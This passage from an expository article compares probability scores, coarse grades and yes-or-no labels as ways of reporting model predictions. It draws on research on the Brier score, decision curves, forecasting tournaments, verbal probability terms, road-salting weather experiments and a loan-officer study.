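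Flores and colleagues, whose "consequentialist critique" judges a classifier by the harm from the decisions it leads to, surveyed which measures papers use to evaluate classifiers. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and checked a handful by hand. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported discrimination and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

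The paper recommends the Brier score because it covers every threshold. The harm from a model's advice is the sum of its errors, with each false positive weighted by the user's threshold and each false negative by 1 minus that threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is twice the average harm per case. (The theorem in the paper's main text omits the factor of two, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) The four calibrated scores have a Brier score of 0.112, so their average harm is 0.056.

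Few groups of users have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the paper proposes a bounded version of the Brier score for a range of thresholds that experts consider plausible. It moves every score outside the range to the nearest end, which changes no decision for users whose thresholds fall within the range. It then calculates the Brier score, subtracts what a perfect forecast would get after the same treatment, and divides by the width of the range. For thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, the calibrated scores get 0.095, the label read with its track record gets 0.106 and the overconfident scores get 0.140. On the full Brier score, the last two were much closer, at 0.120 and 0.126.

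### Decision curves

Medical researchers often use a different method, decision curve analysis, which shows the result at each threshold instead of averaging. It calculates the net benefit of following a model:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases and t is the threshold. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels out. It is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1/7 at a threshold of 0.125.

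A decision curve plots the net benefit against the threshold, along with the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Three points on the funder's curves, per 1,000 proposals, look like this:

| Plan | t = 0.125 (B = 8) | t = 0.5 (B = 2) | t = 0.8 (B = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read everything | 109 | −560 | −2,900 |
| Read what the label marks "valuable" | 126 | 70 | −125 |
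| Use the calibrated scores | 151 | 70 | 25 |
| Use the overconfident scores | 151 | 70 | −125 |

The curves show at which thresholds a model is useful and at which it does harm. A range of reasonable thresholds is enough to use them, so no one has to put a value on every outcome.

*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* uses decision curves to compare two models for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. One had a discrimination of 0.735 but badly underestimated the risk of serious cancer for men at low risk. The other had a discrimination of 0.774 and was much better calibrated. For much of the range of thresholds, the first model had a lower net benefit than giving every man a biopsy, so a doctor would have done better without it at those thresholds, even though its discrimination looks respectable.

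Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, who support decision curves, argued in 2017 that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical usefulness because it includes thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which 20% of patients have the disease. A yes-or-no test that rarely raised false alarms had a lower (better) Brier score than a well-calibrated model, 0.14 against 0.17. But at a threshold of 5%, where missing a case counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the test's net benefit was 0.10, while the model's was 0.16, the same as treating everyone.

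Flores and colleagues accept the example but think it counts only against averaging over all thresholds. With the bounded Brier score for thresholds from 5% to 20%, the well-calibrated model scores better than the test. The eight strategies then rank in the same order as they do by net benefit at 5%, except for treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

They also criticize decision curves. Net benefit counts every true positive as 1 for every patient. But even men who all want to survive prostate cancer may differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment, so finding a cancer is worth more to some of them than to others. The same is true of the funder's readers. After subtracting 1 unit for reading it, a valuable proposal is worth 7 units to the reader with B = 8 and 0.25 to the reader with B = 1.25. The table's 151 and 25 therefore represent gains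 of 1,060 and 6.25, and averaging 151 and 25 would mix two different units. Net benefit is still suitable for comparing two models at a single threshold. To average over users, Flores and colleagues rescale the threshold axis, which turns the area above the curve into a Brier score.

Both methods assume that the user can act on every case that passes the threshold. A reader commenting on the prostate comparison asks what to do when there is only enough money to treat a fixed number of people. In that case only the order of the scores matters, as explained earlier, so the overconfident model would do as well as the calibrated one.

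## How much is lost when probabilities are rounded to a few grades

Instead of using yes-or-no labels or the full set of scores, a funder can sort proposals into a few grades. Readers may find "low", "medium" and "high" easier to handle than a column of decimals. How much information is lost depends on the number of grades and where the funder puts the cuts between them.

### Three grades

Suppose the funder uses three grades, like the "stoplight" displays used in fact-checking. It keeps the scores of 0.05 and 0.20 as its low and medium grades and merges 0.60 and 0.90 into a high grade. The high grade is the same as the label's "valuable" pile, so the funder reports it as 0.675.

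| Reader | With the label | With three grades | With four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2, net gain | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B = 8, net gain | 880 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| B = 1.25, net gain | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Room for 50, valuable proposals found | about 34 | about 34 | 45 |

The reader with B = 8 wants every proposal with a probability above 0.125. The medium grade separates the proposals at 0.20 from those at 0.05, so this reader recovers everything the yes-or-no label lost. The reader with B = 1.25 and the reader with room for 50 both need to tell 0.90 from 0.60, and the third grade doesn't help them do that.

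Which readers benefit from three grades depends on where the cuts fall. If the funder merged 0.05 and 0.20 and kept 0.60 and 0.90 separate, the reader with B = 1.25 would gain 6.25 and the reader with 50 places would find 45 valuable proposals. But the gain for the reader with B = 8 would fall back to 880.

Rounding scores to a grade loses nothing for a reader who would treat all the scores in that grade the same way. Grades can therefore make a reader's decisions worse only if the reader's threshold falls inside a grade. A reader with a fixed number of places loses nothing only if the places run out at the edge of a grade. For example, a reader with room for 200 proposals loses nothing from the three grades, because the high grade contains exactly 200.

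With the funder's first set of grades, only readers with thresholds between 0.60 and 0.90 lose anything. The loss is largest at a threshold of 0.675, where it is worth about 17 readings. The largest loss with the yes-or-no label was about 265 readings.

### Adding more grades

Most real models give scores all along the scale, so some readers will always have thresholds inside a grade. If a grade has width w on the probability scale, its scores are calibrated and evenly spread, and the adviser reports their average, then merging the scores adds w²/12 to the Brier score. Doubling the number of equal grades cuts this loss to a quarter. The loss is 0.021 with two grades, 0.009 with three, and less than 0.002 with seven.

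A reader loses the most from rounding when their threshold is in the middle of a grade. They gain nothing on average from the proposals in that grade, whether they read all of them or none. With the scores, they would read only the upper half and gain B × w/8 for each proposal in the grade. For the reader with B = 2 and three equal grades, that is about 0.08 of a reading for each proposal in the middle grade.

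The same reader loses nothing with two equal-width grades, because the cut is then at 0.5. A finer scale is guaranteed to be at least as good as a coarser one only if it keeps all the coarser scale's cuts.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

This arithmetic assumes calibrated scores, and human experts may not be able to make such fine distinctions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they can. It used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

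The forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the middle of its grade and measured how much worse the Brier score became on each question. With three grades, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

The researchers chose the grades to match the ways US intelligence analysts express doubt. Phrases such as "we judge" indicate only that a claim is probably true, which amounts to two grades. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three. Official lists of terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", have seven. They tried seven grades of equal width and the official 2015 scale, which has narrow grades at the ends and in the middle.

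The table shows the median increase in the Brier score, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Official seven terms | Seven equal grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

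Across all forecasters, the average loss was 11.8% with three grades and 31.4% with two, both larger than the medians. The paper concludes that coarse grades consistently reduce accuracy. They do, but the typical forecaster lost only about 1% with seven grades, and most of the loss comes from using two or three.

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more than anyone else, an average of 562% for two grades. Percentages make these losses look worse than they are, because a superforecaster's Brier score is often close to zero. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal grades, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 13 times as high but still very small. But the change matters to someone with a threshold between 2% and 7%, such as the raisin growers mentioned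 earlier, whose threshold was about 3%.

Rounding to the official scale reduced superforecasters' accuracy by 1.7%, compared with 10.2% for seven equal grades. The position of the cutoffs between grades mattered more here than the number of grades. The official scale's lowest grade ends at 5% instead of 14%, so it keeps more of the distinctions that good forecasters make among unlikely events.

The losses were also largest at the ends of the scale. With seven equal grades, superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, and 1.8% worse for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%, probably because many of those forecasts were too confident. The topic and region of a question hardly affected the loss, and the pattern was similar whether forecasts were made long before the outcome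 or shortly before it.

The researchers also looked for the smallest number of grades at which they could no longer detect a loss from rounding. This number averaged 6.1 across questions, but 42% of questions needed more than seven grades. It averaged 11.3 for individual superforecasters. An hour of training in probability raised a forecaster's number by about 0.65, while education and skill with numbers made no measurable difference. These figures depend on the amount of data, because small losses are easier to detect in a long record.

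The study measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not the decisions people would have based on them. The forecasters also thought in percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards. People who have to pick a term from a list may think differently.

### When people choose the grade themselves

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked US national security officials and members of the public 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others picked from seven terms. The researchers converted both sets of answers to the same seven levels for each question, so percentages gained no scoring advantage from being finer.

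Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap for the public was 11%. People who used percentages gave more extreme answers. Among the officials, these answers were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The researchers suggest that someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers chances as low as 80%. When they converted the words to numbers using averages from earlier studies instead, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. There was no significant gap among the better half of the officials.

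In a later and larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries and found that they were similarly overconfident whether they answered in words or numbers.

Untrained people may lose little by using a short list of terms instead of numerical probabilities, and might even benefit, but skilled forecasters lose information. A calibrated computer model is more like a skilled forecaster, because it doesn't have to translate a feeling into a number.

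### One word, many numbers

When grades have numbers attached, rounding is the only source of lost information. Grades given only in words can lose more, because readers have to guess which probabilities the adviser meant.

In 1961, before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba by exiles, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

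Official scales define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. In US intelligence reports it means 55–80%. An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" on NATO's scale but "very likely" on the American one.

Experts in the same field can disagree even more widely. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less when describing avalanches. One took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. A climber who hears that an avalanche is "likely" can't tell what probability the forecaster means.

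Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to reduce such misunderstandings. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When the sentences contained only words, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of those offered the link clicked on it.

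In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Kucharski asked more than 5,000 people what probability they would assign to each of 19 phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in UK intelligence reports.

Patients often overestimate risks that doctors describe in words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. Someone willing to accept a 20% chance of the side effect might refuse the drug after reading the word but take it after reading the number.

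Language models also differ from people on some words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models mostly stayed close to human averages. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People's answers for that word tend to split between nearly zero and nearly 50%.

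Suppose the funder kept the same grades but called the medium one "possible" instead of reporting 0.20, and the reader with B = 2 took this to mean 51%. Because of the wording alone, that reader would read 300 extra proposals and turn a gain of 70 into a loss of 110.

### Telling officials the odds

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested how people respond to advice in words and in numbers. They wrote three scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. They gave each scenario to 208 officials at the US National War College and 1,458 members of the public, with the probabilities either in words or in percentages. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only one version of the hostage scenario. Readers rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

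In that version, analysts thought it "likely" (or 65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could rescue them if they were there. The mission was "unlikely" (35%) to harm civilians.

The researchers tested the worry that numbers make advice look more rigorous than it is, so that people act too readily. Instead, members of the public who saw numbers supported action 0.45 points less on average. At Air University, support for action fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The War College officials were also more willing to wait when they saw numbers, but their support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which is not significant.

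The officials may have been reacting to different odds as well as to a different format. In the earlier studies that the researchers used to check their scoring, people took "likely" to mean 69% on average, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. Officials who read the words may therefore have thought the rescue had about a 59% chance of succeeding (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians, while those who read the numbers learned that the chances were 52% and 35%. If so, it was reasonable for the officials who saw numbers to be more cautious.

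The scenarios had no right answers, so the experiment can't show which group decided better. It is evidence against the claim that seeing numbers leads people to act. The extra interest in waiting is also consistent with the earlier calculation that an unsure reader often does best to check first.

### Whether the evidence supports such fine numbers

Many intelligence analysts still object to precise numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that they may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

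The difference between probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 can change a decision, because a reader whose threshold for acting is 0.65 should act only at 0.70. The tournament results also show that such distinctions are often informative. Mellers, a co-author of the tournament study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that in geopolitical forecasting, coarse scales discard information from the most accurate forecasters.

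Rounding also doesn't strengthen the evidence. Suppose a funder has so few panel verdicts that the true probability behind a score of 0.60 could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80. If the funder has no reason to favour either end, 0.60 is still the best number for a reader who must decide now. Replacing it with "likely" doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and it also leaves the reader unsure what probability the word means.

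Readers may still need to know how well supported a probability is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be very confident in that estimate. An adviser can report the probability and the strength of the evidence separately, for example "60%, based on 20 past cases", so that readers can see that a further check might change the estimate.

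The objection is stronger when people's numbers are systematically wrong. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials thought were 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. Coarser grades can limit the harm if the adviser bases them on past results. With the overconfident model described earlier, the reader with B = 1.25 did better with the label than with the scores, and better still with corrected scores.

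People can also learn to give better numbers. Friedman had some officials read an explanation, about two minutes long, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't see it.

From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit tried putting a number beside each probability term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first, partly because they feared that readers would take the figures for scientific calculations. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

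## Weather forecasts: decisions made with and without probabilities

Unlike the hostage-rescue scenarios, weather experiments can show whether people decide better with a probability. The outcome of tonight's forecast is known by tomorrow morning, and a forecaster who often says "20%" soon has a record that anyone can check. The US National Weather Service has published the chance of rain since 1965. Researchers can also state the cost of each mistake in money, so they know in advance the probability above which protection is worthwhile, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

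### Salting the roads

Many of these experiments use the same game, in which the player runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each evening the player sees a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decides whether to pay for salt. The game then reveals the actual temperature and charges a penalty if untreated roads froze.

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, had 51 students at Pennsylvania State University play a game in which a company decided each night whether to salt the roads. The company received 30,000 tokens a month and paid 1,000 each time it salted. If it didn't salt and the roads froze, it paid a penalty that depended on the next morning's traffic, from 2,000 tokens for a Saturday night to 10,000 for a Wednesday night. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing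 was above 50% on Saturdays and above 10% on Wednesdays, so a "salt" label based on a single threshold would have been wrong for much of the week. Each student played three games of 30 nights. The researchers then picked one of the games at random and paid the student a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left.

One group saw only the expected temperature and learned that forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. A second group also saw the margin of error for each night. A third saw the margin and the probability of freezing. The first group's decisions had an average expected profit of 14,180 tokens a game, compared with 15,590 for the second and 15,840 for the third. The second and third groups also took less risk.

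The small gap between the second and third groups wasn't significant, perhaps because the second group could work out the probability. The researchers had told these students that the temperature had a two-thirds chance of falling within the margin. If the forecast is 34°F with a margin of 2°F, the remaining one-third chance splits evenly between colder than 32°F and warmer than 36°F, so the chance of freezing is about one in six. Since nobody saw the probability without the margin, the study can't show how useful the probability is on its own.

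Students' actual profits were almost identical, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. In the third game, the group with the most information made the least money. A student can salt sensibly and be unlucky, so Roulston and colleagues judged each decision by its expected profit. Field trials have the same problem. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) shows that giving forecasts to some farmers and comparing payoffs doesn't generally reveal what forecasts are worth, because one season has only one outcome. Researchers who can identify all the decisions a forecast affects are more likely to detect a benefit by looking for changes in those decisions.

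### Advice, a probability, or both

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments that tested a label, which Roulston and colleagues did not do. Joslyn and LeClerc published the experiments in 2012. The players were psychology students at the University of Washington, averaging about 19 years old. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

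LeClerc analysed data from 284 of the 304 students in the first experiment. Everyone played 120 nights and saw the expected temperature. One group saw nothing else. A second also got advice from a "Decision Support Aid" to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 17%. A third also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this").

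The second experiment had 164 students after exclusions and tested advice alone. The third had 170 and tested advice combined with a probability. The table shows the average expected cost of a night's decision when forecasts were fairly accurate. The best policy cost $924.

| Experiment | Temperature only | With advice | With a probability | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,064 | $1,051 | $1,015 | |
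| Second | $1,094 | $1,082 | | |
| Third | $1,121 | | | $1,034 |

Advice alone saved about $12 a night in both experiments that tested it, but neither saving was significant. Following the advice exactly would have given the best possible result, but students in the first experiment gave up on it after only three nights on average. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the 17% rule to some students and told others that the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation improved the average result, although students with advice made somewhat fewer mistakes on nights close to the threshold.

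The probability saved about $49 a night in the first experiment. Over all the nights that LeClerc analysed, students given a probability did significantly better than those given only a temperature, but not significantly better than those given advice. Frequencies worked about as well as percentages.

LeClerc concludes that advice and a probability together work best, but no experiment compared the combination with a probability alone, so its advantage over one is unproven. The combination clearly beat a temperature alone, saving $87 a night, the largest gain over a control group. The control group in the third experiment did worse than the one in the first, however, which makes the gain look larger. In absolute terms, students who had only the probability came closer to the best policy, at $1,015 against $1,034 for students who had both.

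The temperature ranked the nights almost as well as the probability of freezing did, with a correlation of −0.91. Students who saw only the temperature therefore had a usable score rather than a yes-or-no label, but it didn't show how likely a freeze was. Many seem to have allowed for this. Among those who described a cut-off, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

### How far the players fell short

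Every figure in the table is above $1,000, which is what a student would have paid by salting every night without looking at the forecast. Even the students with probabilities paid slightly more than that.

The payments may partly explain this. Students earned a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, which was the balance they would have had after salting every night. Salting every night therefore earned nothing, and a student who had fallen behind had nothing to lose by gambling. Many had run out of virtual money by the last month, and LeClerc left that month out of the main comparison.

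Students also used the wrong threshold. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Those who named a percentage as their threshold gave 31% on average, which would be right if the penalty were about $3,300 instead of $6,000. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, students who saw a probability salted less often than those who did not.

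For the 1,000 proposals, a reader with B = 6 has the same threshold of one in six. If this reader insisted on a 31% chance, they would skip the proposals scored 0.20 and gain no more from the scores than from the label, like the reader with B = 8 who made that mistake earlier.

### When the forecasts got worse

The first experiment also had a block of 60 nights on which the forecasts were off by 6.5°F on average instead of 3.3°F. The expected temperatures were the same, but the larger errors made freezing more likely, so salting was the right choice every night.

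LeClerc compared nights in the two blocks on which students should have salted whether the forecasts were good or poor. Students who saw a percentage or a frequency salted on 64% of these nights when the forecasts were good and on 72% when they were poor. Students without those numbers made worse decisions when the forecasts were poor, salting on 58% of these nights, compared with 63% when the forecasts were good. They had no direct sign that the forecasts had become less reliable, and they seem to have responded to the errors by trusting the forecasts less.

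On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their trust at 2.14 with the temperature alone, 2.21 with advice, 2.58 with a percentage and 2.82 with a frequency. Poor forecasts lowered trust in every group.

These benefits appeared only among the 150 students who saw the good forecasts first. Among the 134 who started with the poor ones, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc takes this as evidence that lost trust is hard to win back, though the students may also have been tired or short of virtual money by then.

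### False alarms

When missing an event is much worse than preparing unnecessarily, good advice produces many false alarms. On the 60 nights with good forecasts, the Decision Support Aid recommended salting 42 times, and the roads stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42 nights. The funder's reader with B = 6 would also get many false alarms, because 305 of the 500 proposals scored 0.20 or higher are poor.

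Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, cites surveys in which only 42% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders left before Hurricanes Andrew and Hugo. One suggested way to get more people to heed warnings is to issue fewer, so that more of them come true. LeClerc tested this in an experiment with 388 students, published with Joslyn in 2015. The penalty for an untreated freeze was now $5,000, which put the correct threshold for salting at 20%. Different groups received advice to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, either with or without the probability. The table gives the average expected cost per night for the 354 students whose results LeClerc analysed.

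| Advice says to salt at | False alarms | If followed exactly | Advice alone | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature averaged $1,084. Raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30% without giving a probability did not significantly change costs, trust or how often students followed the advice. Adding the probability to the advice with the 20% threshold saved $59 a night and made students more likely to follow it. Trust rose a little, but the difference fell just short of significance.

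The advice in the bottom row is the closest these experiments come to a label designed for someone with different costs. Always following it would have been worse than ignoring it. Students who saw only the advice overrode it often enough to do better than if they had always followed it. Those who also saw the probability did almost as well as students whose advice used the correct threshold. The probability let them correct for a badly placed threshold, which is consistent with the argument for scores.

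This experiment directly compares advice with and without a probability, and the combination was clearly better. Again, nobody saw the probability without the advice.

### Forecasts that change

Forecasters often have to choose between updating a forecast and appearing consistent. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes a storm due in western Washington in October 2016. After the first forecast of extraordinary winds, the weather model showed a much lower probability of them. The forecasters kept their public warning and were widely criticized when the storm turned out weaker and farther out to sea.

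Burgeno ran four experiments in which participants advised schools on whether to close for snow. Schools should close if six inches or more fell. Participants saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow fell on Wednesday. The first three experiments used matched forecasts to separate the effect of changing a forecast from the effect of getting it wrong. The fourth used historical forecasts, and half the participants also saw the probability of at least six inches.

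In all four experiments, a changed forecast damaged trust less than a wrong one. Changes also made participants expect a wider range of outcomes and close schools more often. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* reports that changes increased trust in the experiment with historical forecasts. Adding a probability to the forecast strengthened that effect, reduced the loss of trust after inaccurate forecasts, and led to economically better decisions.

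This suggests that an adviser should revise a score when new evidence arrives instead of keeping the old one for consistency. A label hides most of these revisions. If a proposal's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, it is still labelled "valuable", and the reader with B = 1.25 doesn't learn that it is no longer worth reading.

### Different ways to show the same chance

How a forecast presents uncertainty can affect decisions. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) compared speech, text and charts in a version of the salting game where the right threshold was 33%. Participants made economically correct choices most often with charts, less often with text and least often with speech, which led them to take more risks.

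Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, found no such difference. They asked 138 people to choose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000 but could break only ice up to a metre thick, and if the ice was thicker, the company would lose another £8,000 in spoiled vegetables. A large ship cost £5,000 and could break the thicker ice. Participants saw the chance of thick ice in words or in one of three kinds of chart, and their choices were about equally good with all four. The charts did change how much uncertainty people thought there was.

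The scoring in this study is flawed because the large ship counts as the right choice only when the chance of thick ice is above 56%. The large ship costs £4,000 more and avoids a loss of £8,000, so the two ships break even at 50%. The forecasts gave chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At 50% both ships were equally good, yet choosing the large one was scored as wrong. A third of the decisions therefore add only noise to the comparison.

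The study also says nothing about whether probabilities beat single forecasts, because all four displays that it compared showed uncertainty.

### From students to experts

Mulder and colleagues also compared 79 experts, who were forecasters and academics, with 59 non-experts, who were members of the public and people who make weather-related decisions at work. Experts made an average of 1.81 economically correct choices out of three, and non-experts made 1.67. The difference was significant, but random guessing would give 1.5, so neither group did well by this measure. Nobody had money at stake or saw how their choices turned out. The people who most resemble a funder's staff, those who use forecasts in their jobs, were counted as non-experts.

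In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues (2007) studied people who had taken courses in weather forecasting. The participants used historical data to predict wind speeds and decide whether to post an advisory for winds above 20 knots, a warning that matters to small boats. For half of the forecasts, they also saw a colour-coded chart of the probability of such winds. Each person made decisions with and without the chart, so differences between people can't explain the result.

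That study is one of 15 that Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) cite for the main finding of *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, their systematic review of 327 studies. They say that simple probabilistic forecasts beat single-valued ones "in almost all situations and by almost all metrics". People given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better. The later journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds the condition that forecasters present the probabilities well.

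The 15 studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Susan Joslyn is an author of at least eight. The review also mostly compares a probability with a single predicted value, such as a temperature, so it is less informative about the choice between a probability and a verdict. LeClerc's experiments with advice address that choice more directly. Ripberger and colleagues add that the people in experiments on numerical formats rarely represent the US population.

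Some evidence from outside universities also supports giving people probabilities. LeClerc describes a study by Patt in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal mathematics chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel that decided whether the year was wet or dry. They played for small cash prizes, and their choices improved over several rounds. In Grounds's three salting experiments, people who were better with numbers made better decisions, but numerical forecasts didn't seriously harm any group. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, has also accepted the case for probabilities. In its *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, Ken Mylne, who reviewed 25 years of research, says the old assumption that people can't understand probabilities is wrong.

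Experts may know better what their mistakes cost, which would help with the weakness that LeClerc's students showed most clearly. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) gives the example of wind-energy companies, which bid to supply a set amount of energy at a set price and pay a penalty if they fall short, so they have good reason to calculate the best bid from a probability forecast. The same review finds that probabilities bring ordinary users closer to the best policy, though they still miss it, and suggests that many may find it easier to keep a risk below an acceptable level than to weigh every cost.

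Students in LeClerc's road-salting experiments learned the temperature after every decision, whereas a research funder may wait years to see how a project turns out. The students also knew nothing about the weather beyond the forecast, while an expert reading a proposal may know the field, the methods or the applicants. The experiments can't show whether experts combine that knowledge better with a probability than with a label.

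## When loan officers and fact-checkers do as well with fewer categories

Unlike the students in the weather experiments, loan officers and fact-checkers can examine each case themselves and combine what they find with the adviser's number. Two experiments with people who could do this provide the strongest evidence against always showing the number. In the first, professionals made better decisions with a yes-or-no signal than with a probability. In the second, three grades worked as well as the full scale.

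### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, of whom 149 finished the study. They had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Each reviewed real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show which borrowers repaid on time. An application gave the size of the loan, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. Participants earned 10 cents for each loan they approved that was repaid and each loan they denied that was not. Approving a loan therefore paid better on average than denying it when the chance of repayment was above 50%.

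Dreyfuss and Hoong trained a model on the lender's records of 300,000 applicants to estimate that chance. Its discrimination was 0.79. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the model's probability. In the other three they saw a "yes" or "no" instead of the probability, depending on whether it was above 30%, 50% or 70%, respectively.

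| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and probability | 69.8% |
| Application and yes or no, cut at 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and yes or no, cut at 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and yes or no, cut at 70% | 66.6% |

The label with a 50% cutoff significantly outperformed both the probability, by 4 percentage points, and the application alone, by 6. The probability's 2-point advantage over the application alone was not significant. Specialists also took 42.6 seconds per decision with the 50% label, about 7% less than with the probability.

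Most of the gain came from close calls, where the model's probability was between 34% and 66%. In these cases, specialists were right 60.9% of the time without the model, 57.8% when they saw the probability, and 66.3% when they saw the 50% label. The label made much less difference for applicants the model rated as clearly good or clearly bad.

Nobody did very well. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model's 50% cutoff would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best label, specialists overrode the model often enough to lose about half the benefit they could have gained from it.

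The 4-point gain also shrinks to 2.9 points when Dreyfuss and Hoong account for some applications being harder than others, though it remains statistically significant. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, the gain in the same comparison is 1.8 points and not significant.

### Why less information can help

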